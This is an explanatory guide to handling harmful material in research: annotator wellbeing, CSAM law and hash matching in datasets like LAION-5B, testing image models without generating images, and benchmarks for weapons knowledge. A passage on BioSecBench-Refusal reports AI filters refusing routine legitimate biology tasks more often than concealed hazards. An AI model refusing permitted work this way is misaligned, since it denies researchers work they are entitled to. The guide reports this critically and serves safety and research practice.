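| Original wording | 12.0 | 2.0 | 79% | 18.1 |
| Target covered | 10.7 | 2.7 | 75% | 18.1 |
| Offensive words softened | 10.4 | 0.2 | 80% | 26.1 |
| Both, original on request | 10.4 | −0.3 | 79% | 25.2 |

Mood fell sharply and fatigue rose in every group, and neither differed significantly between groups afterwards. With 20 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a large benefit, of roughly 0.9 standard deviations, so a modest one remains possible. The softened versions also took about 40% longer, it seems partly because people had to work out what the writer had originally said. An annotator paid per comment would have earned nearly a third less per hour.

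Softening the comments also distorts labels that are meant to record severity. People who saw the original comments rated the hateful ones 3.94 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.56 to 3.66 in the other groups. A dataset labelled from softened comments would understate the abuse, and a classifier trained on it might do the same.

Three-quarters of those who saw only softened wording said it had protected their wellbeing, but as with the blurred images, the measurements of mood did not show this. Some participants said they felt less likely to absorb the writers' opinions, a benefit that questionnaires on mood and fatigue would miss. Others said that hate aimed at their own gender or group would hurt more if they could see the target. This is a problem for a team that follows Kirk and colleagues in asking the people subjected to abuse to decide what counts as harmful, because the annotators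 best placed to judge may also be the ones the material hurts most.

### Breaks, colleagues, counselling and pay

Moderators often have 10 to 30 seconds for a decision, but researchers who study extremist propaganda may return to the same material for months, as investigators do. Investigators usually see worse material. *The mental health of officials who regularly examine child sexual abuse material* surveyed 500 such officials. Those who took breaks had slightly fewer symptoms of post-traumatic stress and better wellbeing. The same was true of those who talked to other officers on the case, who also had fewer symptoms of depression and anxiety. Masking some of the images made no detectable difference. These links are weak, and taking breaks accounts for less than 1% of the variation in post-traumatic symptoms. Healthier people may also find it easier to stop or to talk, which could explain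 the links.

What annotators do during breaks seems to have a limited effect on how they feel. In *Awe Versus Aww* (2022), more than 300 experienced moderators judged 200 invented posts, and breaks to look at pictures of baby animals or grand landscapes did little good. The longer people had worked as moderators, the worse they felt. Park and colleagues cite another experiment in which pleasant videos reduced negative feelings among people labelling footage of car accidents, so the results may depend on the material or on the annotators' experience.

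None of these studies tested a daily time limit or a rota. If Spence and DeMarco's pattern is causal, giving each person harmful items on two days a week should be better than giving them a few every day. If harm instead rises steadily with each item, a rota would spread the harm more fairly across more people but wouldn't reduce the total.

Microsoft's red team recommends in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) that testers be able to disengage when they need to. Being able to opt out also keeps consent meaningful after the first day, since few people can predict how the hundredth threat will affect them. But it can distort the labels if annotators skip the worst items, or if members of one targeted group skip more than others, because the dataset will lack those judgements. The team should pass skipped items to someone else and count them, without asking for reasons.

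Counselling is popular with employers, but the evidence for it is mixed. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, moderators who used their company's wellbeing services had less secondary trauma than those who didn't, but not significantly less general distress. Moderators who worried about confidentiality were much more distressed, so a service that reports to management may be of little use. According to *When Testing AI Tests Us*, some moderators avoided counsellors for fear of traumatising them, and contract workers often lacked the health benefits to see one. In an earlier survey it cites, talking to colleagues was associated with lower distress, but using mental health services was not.

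Training people to cope has not been properly tested either. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) followed 311 moderators at the outsourcing company TaskUs who attended resilience sessions during paid hours. Among the 131 with data from all three rounds, secondary traumatic stress did not change significantly (from 20.2 to 21.2 on a scale of 10 to 50), while burnout rose slightly. Savio and colleagues, all TaskUs employees, suggest that the programme kept people stable. But the study had no comparison group, the company screens applicants for psychological suitability, and the 180 people missing from the last round had started with slightly higher stress, about 21.8. The team argues that denying training to a control group would be unethical, and proposes comparing two programmes in future work, which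 would avoid that problem.

Pay affects whether annotators can use the other safeguards. Annotators who can't afford to lose the job can't freely refuse the work, and those paid per item lose money whenever they take a break. Hourly pay that covers breaks and skipped items removes that loss, whether or not it reduces symptoms.

### Brief, check in, limit, support, debrief

Kirk and colleagues recommend five steps for handling harmful text during a project. Nobody appears to have tested the steps together.

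1. Brief: the team reviews earlier research and assesses the likely risks before anyone opens the data. At least one member should have done such work before, and nobody should do it alone.
2. Check in: everyone, including annotators, has regular conversations about how the work is affecting them, with both an anonymous and a personal way to report problems.
3. Limit: the team reduces how much harmful text people read, and how many people read it.
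4. Support: the project provides counselling or, if a small laboratory can't pay for it, directs people to university services or free public resources.
5. Debrief: at the end, the team discusses what the work achieved, what went wrong and what to change next time.

Check-ins fit the evidence best, because talking to colleagues is one of the few habits linked to lower distress in more than one survey. They are harder to arrange with crowd workers the researchers never meet.

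Limiting exposure offers the most certain benefit, since annotators can't be upset by text they don't read. One method is active learning, in which a model picks the items whose labels would teach it most, so people label fewer items. Kirk and colleagues also suggest masking harmful words for annotators, but they recognise that this can interfere with the task, and *HateBuffer* supports their concern.

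Another simple measure is to write the code with dummy data. An engineer building a program to clean forum posts can use a file with the same columns as the real one and sentences such as "This is test message 14", as long as it also contains the features that break software, such as emoji, empty fields, very long messages and text written from right to left. The team switches to the real file only once the program runs. Even then, error messages can give a row number instead of printing the text, so that engineers don't see harmful messages while fixing bugs.

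### What models can read instead of people

Language models can now do much of the reading. In the test by Mendu and colleagues described earlier, a model found about four-fifths of the toxic web pages. Human readers are also imperfect. In *HateBuffer*, the people who saw the original wording deleted only 62% of the comments that the dataset classed as hateful, although the two tasks are too different to compare directly.

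High scores can also hide unstable labels. Park and colleagues cite a reanalysis of a popular toxicity test on which a classifier had scored 0.95 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing). The score dropped to 0.73 after the analysts accounted for annotators contradicting themselves. Newer models are considerably better, but they can't recover a correct answer if the annotators never agreed on one.

Suppose a team has 10,000 messages, 1,000 of them harmful. If three people read each message, 3,000 of the 30,000 readings are of harmful text. Alternatively, a model could sort the messages first. One person would then read each message in a random 5% sample of those the model classifies with high confidence, and three people would read each uncertain one. The rates in the table are assumptions for illustration.

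| Model's verdict | Messages | Actually harmful | Human readings | Harmful readings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless | 7,500 | 60 | 375 | 3 |
| Harmful | 500 | 480 | 25 | 24 |
| Uncertain | 2,000 | 460 | 6,000 | 1,380 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,000 | 6,400 | 1,407 |

Pre-sorting with a model cuts the number of readings by 79% but the number of harmful readings by only 53%, because the model removes mostly harmless messages. The harmful share of what annotators read rises from 10% to 22%, so someone who reads 200 messages a day will see 44 harmful ones instead of 20. The work will take 32 person-days instead of 150, but each day will be harder on annotators, so a team that pre-sorts should lower the daily quota too. It could also call in the third reader only when the first two disagree. If that happens with one uncertain message in five, the total drops to 4,800 readings.

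The sampled check found three harmful messages among 375, which suggests that the model missed about 60 in all, but the result is consistent with a true number anywhere from about 12 to 175. A check of this size would also probably miss a new slur that occurs in ten messages. It is better to add a second sample from places where the model is likely to fail.

Those places are fairly predictable. Models can confuse abuse with counter-speech, which repeats hateful language to oppose it, or with a group's own use of a reclaimed slur. Their training data may not include a term that appeared last month. The meaning of some messages depends on a news event or an earlier reply that isn't in the file. People also have to read whatever the model refuses to process, as Dahir did with the 34 chatbot answers that a safety layer had blocked, and these may include some of the worst items. When groups disagree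 about whether a text is harmful, a model's single label doesn't record the disagreement, so a study of such disagreement needs human readers for every item.

Synthetic data consists of messages that people or models invent, such as the 200 fake posts in *Awe Versus Aww*. It protects the writers and targets of real posts, but it doesn't fully protect annotators and researchers, because invented abuse can still be unpleasant to read and somebody has to check that it is realistic and correctly labelled. For *HateBuffer*, a language model wrote ten softer versions of each comment, and the two lead researchers then had to pick three by hand. Synthetic messages are most useful for training annotators, testing software and filling known gaps, with a smaller set of real messages to show whether the results carry over.

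### Harassment after publication

Some of the worst abuse researchers read arrives after the project is over. Kirk and colleagues describe two cases. A paper on gender bias in language models set off a wave of misogynistic attacks on its lead author on Twitter. The researchers who wrote the online misogyny paper mentioned earlier also faced attacks from politicians, hostile opinion pieces in national newspapers, and freedom of information requests made only to waste their time. Other researchers have received death threats or had armed police sent to their homes by a false emergency call. These cases show that harassment can reach a researcher's employer, funders and family, though they don't show how common it is.

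Kirk and colleagues recommend that before publication, researchers tell their institution, including its press and legal staff, what is about to appear and that it may attract harassment. Researchers should also search for themselves online and remove private phone numbers, email addresses and anything else an attacker could use. They don't have to accept every interview, and it is worth reading a journalist's earlier work before agreeing to one. Kirk and colleagues also advise finding colleagues or friends to talk to in case of a backlash.

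Nobody seems to have measured how well these precautions work, but most take little effort. Annotators need the same consideration as authors. Thanking them by name in a paper gives them deserved credit but may also give harassers a list of targets, so the team should ask each person first. A shared project address is safer for correspondence than a personal one, because several people can take turns reading the messages and whoever is being attacked doesn't have to open them.

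## What may a researcher do with material that is illegal to possess?

Researchers may do very little with child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Most countries make it a crime just to possess an abuse image, with narrow exceptions that seldom mention research. A team that collects such images to train a filter may commit the same offence as any other collector, even if the filter would protect children. Blurring the images for annotators doesn't change this, because the team still holds the originals.

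The ban is strict because each photograph records the abuse of a real child, and every new copy prolongs the harm. But it also means that people who build datasets or test models have had to find ways to look for the material without viewing or keeping it.

### Possession law in three countries

The table gives a simplified picture of the law in the United States, in England and Wales, and in Germany.

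| Country | Images covered | If someone acquires an image by accident | Room for research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Images of real children, and computer-made images that look the same | A defence for fewer than three images, if the person promptly destroys or reports them and lets nobody but the police see them | No general exception |
| England and Wales | Photographs, realistic computer-made images and certain drawings | A defence for people who had no reason to suspect what they held, or who received it unasked and didn't keep it too long | A "legitimate reason" can excuse possession, but not making a copy |
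| Germany | Material showing a real or realistic event | No offence without intent | An exception for official tasks and professional duties |

The American defence is of little use to people who build datasets. Someone who downloads a million pictures and finds three illegal ones cannot use it, although prosecutors would still have to prove that the person knew about the images.

In *Atkins v DPP* (2000), which concerned a university lecturer, the High Court in England accepted that genuine research could be a legitimate reason for possessing abuse images, but told courts to be sceptical of such claims. English courts also treat deliberately downloading such an image as making one, so a researcher who does this can't rely on having a legitimate reason and would have to prove that the copy was necessary to prevent, detect or investigate crime.

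The German exception covers only acts that exclusively serve the official task or professional duty. An academic might qualify, but assuming this without legal advice would be risky.

The countries also differ on AI-generated child abuse images. Gullon-Scott (2026) argues that a US ruling on such images would not hold in Britain. British law treats a realistic computer-made image, which it calls a pseudo-photograph, much like a photograph.

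Most of this law concerns images, but possessing text can be illegal too. Britain bans possessing "paedophile manuals", meaning written advice on how to abuse children. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* extends the ban to advice on creating abuse images, though this change is not yet in force. Anyone who samples forum posts or chatbot conversations in bulk could pick up such a text without noticing.

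British law is less strict with researchers who hold terrorist documents than with those who hold abuse images. Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to possess, or view online, information likely to be useful to someone preparing an act of terrorism. Since 2019 the Act has expressly counted academic research as a reasonable excuse. If a defendant produces enough evidence to raise that excuse, the prosecution has to disprove it, whereas a person charged with possessing an abuse image has to prove their legitimate reason. But a defence doesn't prevent an arrest. In 2008, before the Act mentioned research, police held a master's student at the University of Nottingham for nearly a week over an al-Qaeda manual downloaded for research, then released the student without charge. A team that needs such documents should record beforehand why it needs them and who may open them.

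### How hash matching works

Anyone can check a guess against a plain hash, which makes it a poor mask for a domain name but lets child protection organisations help others recognise an illegal image without having a copy of it. Hash matching has four steps:

1. An analyst with legal authority confirms that an image is illegal and adds its hash to a list.
2. A researcher's software, or an outside service, computes the hash of each file in a dataset.
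3. The software compares these hashes with the list.
4. If two hashes match, the software blocks the file and records its location for a report, without displaying it.

The two main kinds of hash are cryptographic and perceptual. A cryptographic hash, such as MD5 or SHA-256, changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash is based on what the picture looks like. PhotoDNA, Microsoft's widely used version, reduces the image to greyscale at a standard size, divides it into a grid and records how brightness changes in each part. A resized copy gets a similar hash, and the software reports a match if two hashes are close enough.

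| Image | Cryptographic hash | Perceptual hash | Classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact copy of a listed image | Match | Match | Probably flagged |
| Resized copy of a listed image | No match | Usually a match | Probably flagged |
| New image that is on no list | No match | No match | May be flagged |
| Listed image whose link is now dead | Match, if the dataset recorded the hash earlier | No check possible without an earlier hash | No check possible |

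Hash matching misses material that no analyst has seen. A classifier can find some of it by estimating how likely an image is to be illegal, but it makes more mistakes, and someone with authority has to check its results. *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, will require large platforms to look for previously unseen CSAM in content that users share publicly. The rules would take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them.

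Perceptual matching also needs some human checking, especially on very large datasets. If it wrongly matched one harmless picture in a million, it would produce 5,800 false matches in a dataset of 5.8 billion images.

### How Stanford searched LAION-5B

LAION, a German nonprofit, compiled LAION-5B, a dataset of about that size, from Common Crawl. Developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion, a popular family of image generators. The dataset contains captions, links to images and some technical data, but not the images themselves. Anyone who wants to train a model on it has to download the images from the links.

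David Thiel, then chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, began searching it for CSAM in about September 2023, after someone outside Stanford had reported problematic content but couldn't get anyone to act. Thiel explained how the search worked in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*.

The team sent the images' web addresses to PhotoDNA, which fetched the images and compared them with known CSAM, so the team didn't have to download them. By default, the service accepted about five addresses a second, and checking the whole dataset at that rate would have taken nearly 37 years. The team therefore started with the images that LAION's own software had rated most likely to be unsafe.

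The team passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), a charity whose staff may lawfully look at such images. They removed false matches, which mattered because the team used the confirmed images to find others. Images, like tokens, can have embeddings, and images of similar subjects have similar embeddings. The team searched for embeddings close to those of the confirmed images and found hundreds of thousands of new candidates, which it also sent to PhotoDNA.

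To look for unknown material, the team used a classifier from Thorn, a child safety nonprofit, to score images that PhotoDNA had not matched, and sent the addresses of the highest-scoring images to C3P. It also compared the cryptographic hashes in LAION's data with a list from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearinghouse for reports of child sexual exploitation.

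The search found 3,226 suspected images, and outside experts validated 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* (2023). The validated images are about one in 5.8 million of the dataset's entries. About 30% of the links the team checked were already dead, so people who had downloaded the dataset earlier may have had more suspected images. Thiel guessed the true number was two to five times what the search had found.

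Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* states that the researchers did not view any abuse content and reported their matches to NCMEC and C3P. They may still have held some, because they ran Thorn's classifier in a temporary cloud environment, which must have loaded each image at least briefly to analyse it. This setup seems a sensible way to limit the risk, but another team shouldn't copy it without legal advice and an agreement with the organisations involved.

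*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) concluded that anyone who had downloaded LAION-5B's images, even in late 2023, probably had thousands of illegal ones. Thiel told Hendrix that nobody was quite sure what this meant legally, because possession laws usually address more intentional conduct than having a thousand illegal images among nearly six billion. But a laboratory that had read the report could hardly claim it had no reason to suspect its copy contained illegal images.

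### Cleaning a dataset without publishing a directory

LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023. Deleting the illegal links and publishing the rest would have let anyone with the old version compare the two and obtain a list of links to CSAM.

*Releasing Re-LAION-5B* (LAION, 2024) describes how LAION removed suspect links without opening them. LAION received about 16.2 million hashes from C3P and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline that finds and removes abuse images online, and another 3,114 from Thiel. In early 2023, it had computed hashes of the dataset's original images to stop anyone from slipping in altered pictures. It compared those hashes with the lists it received and removed 2,236 links. The counts for the three sources add up to 2,861, presumably because some links matched more than one list.

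To hide these links, LAION also removed tens of millions of others that had high "unsafe" scores and suspicious keywords. The less filtered of the two new versions, released in August 2024, has about 65 million fewer entries than the original, so about one in 29,000 removed links was a match. Laboratories with old copies can delete everything missing from the new version without learning which links were illegal.

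LAION says 2,236 is a strict upper bound on the number of links to potential CSAM known to its partners, since many of the links were probably dead. The bound covers only copies that its method could detect. The method relied mainly on exact hashes, which miss resized images, and no list contains images that nobody has reported. The new version is much safer than the old one, but LAION can't guarantee that it contains no links to CSAM.

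Ordinary researchers can't just download the hash lists. LAION and Stanford got them through agreements with child protection organisations, and LAION recommended a common scheme to supply the lists to others who build datasets from the web. A small team may do better to ask for a checking service than for a list. It should do so before downloading anything, because a match found afterwards means the team already has the image.

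### NudeNet and the developer Google locked out

NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images for training software to detect nudity, had been available on a file-sharing site for academics since June 2019. In 2025, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) found nearly 680 images in the dataset that it knew or suspected to be abusive or otherwise harmful images of minors. More than 120 showed identified or known victims. C3P's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* says that analysts combined image matching with manual review and did not search for unknown child sexual abuse material, so the dataset may have contained more.

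About one image in 1,000 was therefore known or suspected, compared with one in 1.8 million in LAION-5B. The methods differed too much for an exact comparison, but a gap this large makes sense because NudeNet's compiler deliberately gathered nude images, partly from adult sites, where it is often hard to tell whether the person shown is an adult.

C3P found more than 250 academic works that cited NudeNet, used it, or used a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 it examined more closely, 13 had used the dataset and 29 had relied on the classifier. Researchers who used only the classifier never held the illegal images, but their software was trained on them. The file-sharing site no longer offers the identified images, but researchers may still have copies they downloaded earlier.

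The investigation began with a tip from Mark Russo, an independent developer who was building an app to detect explicit images on a user's device. According to *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data*, Russo had unzipped NudeNet into a Google Drive folder to test the app, and Google soon suspended his account. He reported the dataset to child safety organisations, but 404 Media reports that he was locked out of his accounts for months.

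Google's reaction is understandable. Google's *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material* explains that the company compares uploads with confirmed CSAM and lets people appeal if they think it disabled their account by mistake. Russo's difficulty was that the match seems to have been correct. Hash matching can identify an image, but it can't establish why someone has it. A researcher who keeps email, code and a doctoral thesis in the same account could lose access to all of them, so unchecked image collections don't belong in personal cloud storage.

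### Permission to test a model

If a tester prompts an image generator to find out whether it can produce CSAM, and it does, the tester has created an illegal image. Hanson (2025), a British minister, wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that companies were "legally blocked" from running such tests or faced "significant legal risk".

Section 111 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, in force since 29 June 2026, lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised testers a defence. A tester may investigate whether someone has made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, or test whether it could be used to do so. The regulations can attach conditions to an authorisation, impose fees, and make it an offence to break the conditions.

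The Act does not limit authorisation to particular kinds of organisation, so a university team could presumably apply. MLex's *AI developers to face new UK testing rules* (2025) gives the IWF as an example of an approved tester. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records supporters of the defence in the House of Lords saying it could help technology companies find weaknesses in their own models.

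The defence can cover making, distributing and possessing indecent images of children, and possessing a paedophile manual. It can also cover extreme pornography and some offences involving intimate images of adults. It extends to a new offence of making, possessing or supplying software designed to generate child abuse images, which has a maximum sentence of five years. That offence was not yet in force in the published version of the Act. The defence does not cover terrorism offences, so a team testing whether a chatbot will write a terrorist manual has to rely on the research excuse in the Terrorism Act.

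As of early December 2026, the government does not appear to have made the regulations, so nobody can use the defence yet. Even then, it will be of limited help to dataset auditors, because it applies to testing what a technology can create, and searching a training corpus for illegal images wouldn't necessarily qualify.

American proposals have focused more on datasets. In July 2025, Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced the PROACTIV AI Data Act. It would encourage developers to screen training data for known CSAM and give some liability protection to those who follow federal guidance, but it would not clearly protect someone who prompts a model for illegal images. In July 2026, the lead researcher on a new testing method complained that the law ruled out the usual way of evaluating a model, according to MIT's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*.

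### Testing an image model without generating images

The paper behind that announcement is *Evaluation without Generation*, by Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) at MIT, Boston University and Thorn. They test LoRA adaptors, which are small add-on files that make an image generator specialise in a style or subject, such as watercolours. Offenders make adaptors that specialise in CSAM, and these are easy to share because they are small.

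An image generator starts with random noise and removes it in a series of steps until a picture emerges. Suriyakumar and colleagues give the adapted model random noise without any prompt and record numbers from inside the model at each step. They never convert the result into a picture. In its simplest form, their method averages these numbers:

Φ = (1 / mT) × Σⱼ Σₜ H(j, t)

Here *m* is the number of noise samples, *T* is the number of steps, and *H*(*j*, *t*) is the list of internal numbers for sample *j* at step *t*. The average, Φ, is a fingerprint of what the adaptor does to the model. A classifier then learns to distinguish the fingerprints of harmless, adult and illegal adaptors. The team calls this Gaussian probing, after the bell-curve distribution of the noise.

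Other researchers have improved similar methods by searching for the most revealing inputs. Suriyakumar and colleagues decided against this because such a search might find inputs that would generate CSAM, and a court might regard the search as showing intent to generate it.

They first tried the method on legal material, training 1,000 adaptors on harmless images and 1,000 on adult pornography. The method could usually distinguish the pornography adaptors from the harmless ones, even when the image collections behind them were new to the classifier. For two of the three image generators, it could barely distinguish one harmless collection from another, which is good evidence that it responds to the type of content rather than quirks of a particular collection.

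For the main test, the team got access to illegal adaptors through authorised organisations, which kept the files. The method identified every adaptor. The last column of the table gives the highest true miss rate that would still leave a 5% chance of this result, assuming the adaptors are independent and typical.

| Image generator | Illegal adaptors tested | Identified | Possible miss rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
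| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 18 | Up to 15% |
| SDXL 1.0 | 34 | 34 | Up to 8% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 74 | Up to 4% |

The method caught all the illegal adaptors it was tested on. MIT describes this as 100 percent accuracy, but the figure is recall, which doesn't count false alarms. The method wrongly flagged 4.21% of harmless adaptors for FLUX.1-dev and under 1% for the other two generators. The team could use only 4 noise samples for FLUX.1-dev instead of 512, which may explain some of the difference. The method also flagged a few adult adaptors, but some of those may have been trained on CSAM.

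Even a low rate of false alarms matters on a large platform. If users upload 100,000 adaptors, of which 100 are illegal, a false-alarm rate of 1% produces about 1,000 false alarms, and fewer than one in ten flagged files is illegal. A moderator would normally check the flagged files by generating some pictures, which the law forbids. The method is therefore better suited to holding back uploads for further investigation than to proving a crime.

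It also covers only part of the problem, because Suriyakumar and colleagues tested adaptors trained directly on illegal images, not combinations of adaptors or complete models. A generator that has learned from pictures of children and from adult pornography may be able to combine the two without having seen any CSAM. To avoid helping offenders, the paper doesn't reveal where the illegal adaptors came from or who confirmed what they were. This is justified, but it means outsiders can repeat only the experiments on legal material, not the main test.

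Researchers can also test a model for a legal ability that is closely related to the illegal one. In a study described by CISPA, a German research centre, researchers tested whether removing pictures of children from training data stops an image generator from depicting children at all. The protection was limited because automated tools missed some of the pictures, and the generator could still learn from those that remained. The study provided useful evidence about a safeguard that many developers have promised to adopt, without anyone having to attempt anything illegal. Ana-Maria Cretu, who led the study, still wants better substitutes that reflect what someone with bad intentions would try.

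### What to do on finding suspected CSAM

Someone who finds suspected CSAM should stop, halt any program still downloading or displaying files, make no copies, and report the material. They should not open neighbouring files to gauge the extent of the problem or ask a colleague for a second opinion, because each exposes another person and may be another offence. Hotline analysts are there to assess the material.

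Taking a screenshot, attaching the file to an email, or uploading it to a shared folder creates another copy. A researcher who finds such material can instead record the web address or file name, the dataset and its version, and the time. These notes also need protection, because a web address may lead straight to the image.

A researcher who finds illegal material online can report its address to NCMEC's CyberTipline in the United States, the IWF in Britain or Cybertip.ca in Canada. If the files are already on a university's computers, the researcher should contact its legal office at once, and the university should take the matter to the police. Meanwhile, an administrator can disconnect the storage and block access. It is better to ask the police promptly before deleting anything, because deletion can destroy evidence and leave copies in backups.

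The finder should also tell the dataset's maintainers, but privately, and should leave the material's address out of public bug reports. LAION complained that it had learned of Stanford's findings from a journalist one day before publication, although Stanford had known about them for weeks or months. The complaint seems fair, because people could keep downloading the dataset in the meantime. C3P recommends that dataset distributors give users a way to report illegal content, and that ethics boards ask where a team's images come from.

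## How is weapons-related text handled when the danger lies in what it teaches?

The danger of weapons-related text is that someone will learn from it how to hurt people. Most of it, unlike an abuse image, is legal to possess, and much of it comes from ordinary scientific journals and neither upsets readers nor reveals anything about anyone's private life. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) gave such dangers their name. The paper opens by acknowledging a common presumption in favour of knowledge, which means that anyone who wants to withhold information has to justify it.

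*Types of information hazards* summarises Bostrom's typology, which separates hazards that need different precautions. A data hazard lies in specific data, such as a blueprint. An idea hazard lies in a general idea that is dangerous even without the details, and an attention hazard arises when somebody points out something potent that is already known. A team can contain a data hazard by keeping a file private, but this doesn't contain an idea hazard if the paper's title gives the idea away. A reading list of only published articles can still be an attention hazard.

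### Why masking and warnings do not help

Suppose an author masks the ingredients in this harmless recipe:

"Stir [SUBSTANCE A] into warm water and wait ten minutes for it to foam. Mix in [SUBSTANCE B] and salt, leave the mixture until it has doubled in size, and heat it to 220 degrees."

Redacting the ingredients from weapons instructions leaves the method in place, as it would in a bread recipe. Anyone who has baked bread will fill in yeast and flour, and someone who hasn't will still learn the order of the steps, the waiting time and the temperature. To remove the method, the author would also have to delete the verbs and numbers, which would leave nothing worth printing. A faithful paraphrase preserves the method too, and a content warning may only show people who want to misuse the text where to look.

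The tone of a text is also a poor guide to how dangerous it is. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can tell alarming words from actual hazards. Fourteen specialists wrote 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 fictional tasks that concealed a hazard in a plainly worded request. Many of the routine tasks were full of words like "pathogen". Across 16 combinations of model and software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% for the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% for the concealed hazards. Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones. Most refusals came from companies' filters, which blocked the request before the model could reason about it.

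Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the filters react to surface wording. They note that systems that refused more routine tasks also refused more hazardous ones (a correlation of 0.91), but this could mean that some companies are stricter about everything. The higher refusal rate for legitimate work is better evidence, although the specialists had deliberately kept obvious warning words out of the hazardous tasks. A team that screens its own dataset for frightening words can expect similar mistakes.

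### How researchers built the WMDP benchmark

To test whether a model has dangerous knowledge, researchers need questions about it, but a good set of questions and answers could itself teach the subject. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) tried to solve this problem with proxy questions, which test related knowledge without stating the dangerous knowledge itself. The original Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark had 4,157 multiple-choice questions (1,520 on biology, 2,225 on computer security and 412 on chemistry) and cost more than $200,000 to develop.

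The work had six steps:

1. Specialists described the stages an attacker would have to go through and where an AI model might help.
2. They wrote questions that approximate the knowledge needed at those stages.
3. At least two experts from different organisations checked the quality of every question.
4. Experts flagged questions they considered sensitive, and the team removed all of them immediately.
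5. Two more experts judged whether each biology and chemistry question was sensitive.
6. With help from outside lawyers, the team checked the collection against American export controls.

There are three kinds of proxy questions. A bakery could use the same kinds to test whether a chatbot knows its secret bread recipe without revealing it.

| Kind of question | What it tests | The bakery's version |
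| --- | --- | --- |
| Precursor | Knowledge that leads up to the dangerous kind | How do bakers develop a new sourdough? |
| Neighbour | A similar but less sensitive topic | How long should an ordinary rye loaf rise? |
| Component | One part of the whole | What does steam do to a crust? |

According to Li and colleagues, a model that scores low on these questions probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but one that scores high may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan.

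They were cautious about topics as well as questions, and decided that a public benchmark could not list every relevant area of biology. When they showed a model complying with a hazardous request, they cut off its answer after one general sentence.

Li and colleagues kept 122 biology questions that they had removed during screening as too sensitive, and used them as a private test. Two models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones. Scores on both sets fell by similar amounts after unlearning, a process that tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained model. Because there are only 122 private questions, each private score is uncertain by 8 or 9 percentage points either way. The result supports using the public questions as a proxy for more sensitive knowledge, but not as a measure of what someone could do in a laboratory.

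Later users found a more basic flaw in WMDP, which is that some questions can be answered from the answer choices alone. According to *Deep Ignorance*, a model that always picks the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing. Its team also discarded every question that three other models could answer without seeing the question. This left 868 of the 1,273 biology questions in the current version, as counted in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026). *The LLM Mirage* (2026) objects that WMDP mostly measures what a model knows, not whether it can carry out a procedure.

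### Test sets that stay private

Newer tests focus on practical laboratory work, and their makers have published less. Götting and colleagues introduced the Virology Capabilities Test in 2025 to measure how well a model can work out why an experiment failed, and reported an average score of 22.1% for expert virologists. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that the test excludes explicitly hazardous material, and that 172 of its 279 questions require images. Beam's developers used only the other 107, so their results aren't comparable with scores on the full test.

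The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a model from Meta, sorts tests by sensitivity. It lists WMDP as public, the Virology Capabilities Test as private and dual-use (relevant to both legitimate science and misuse), and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test and one of Meta's own tests as private and high-risk. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their potential use in weapons.

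| Test set | What outsiders can see | What is restricted | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WMDP (2024) | The questions and answers | 122 sensitive questions; the biology papers behind the test require registration | Anyone should be able to measure and reduce hazardous knowledge |
| Virology Capabilities Test (2025) | A description and experts' scores | The question set, which several developers have used | Probably that it records practical know-how and that models could train on it |
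| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | A general description | The question set | The pathogens could serve as weapons |
| BioSecBench-Refusal (2026) | Two example tasks and the overall results | The full set of 107 tasks | Accepted practice in biosecurity research |

A test can also measure a dangerous skill on harmless material. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) set AI agents three tasks in molecular biology and advise test designers to measure dual-use skills "while minimizing information hazards". All the agents did better than the median human expert on every task. To find out whether this carried over to a real laboratory, the team had a model write instructions for a robot that assembles DNA. They used a standard commercial kit and the supplier's test DNA, so the robot made nothing worrying. All three attempts worked.

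### Where export-control and secrecy law applies

Li and colleagues checked WMDP against two sets of American export rules. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations cover military equipment and related technical data, and the Export Administration Regulations cover civilian technology with military uses. Posting controlled information online can count as an export, and so can showing it to a foreign colleague in the United States. Both sets of rules largely exempt information that is already public, so a question taken from an open journal is seldom a problem. A test of practical know-how needs more care because the experts who write it may include unpublished information.

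Nuclear weapons are subject to stricter secrecy. The US Atomic Energy Act restricts information about their design until the government declassifies it, and officials have applied this even to private citizens' own work. This may be one reason why WMDP has no nuclear questions, despite its name. Public benchmarks can cover nuclear policy instead. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2026) uses 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations, 76 of them about escalation. Researchers can use these to test whether a model tends to recommend a nuclear threat, without needing to know how a weapon works.

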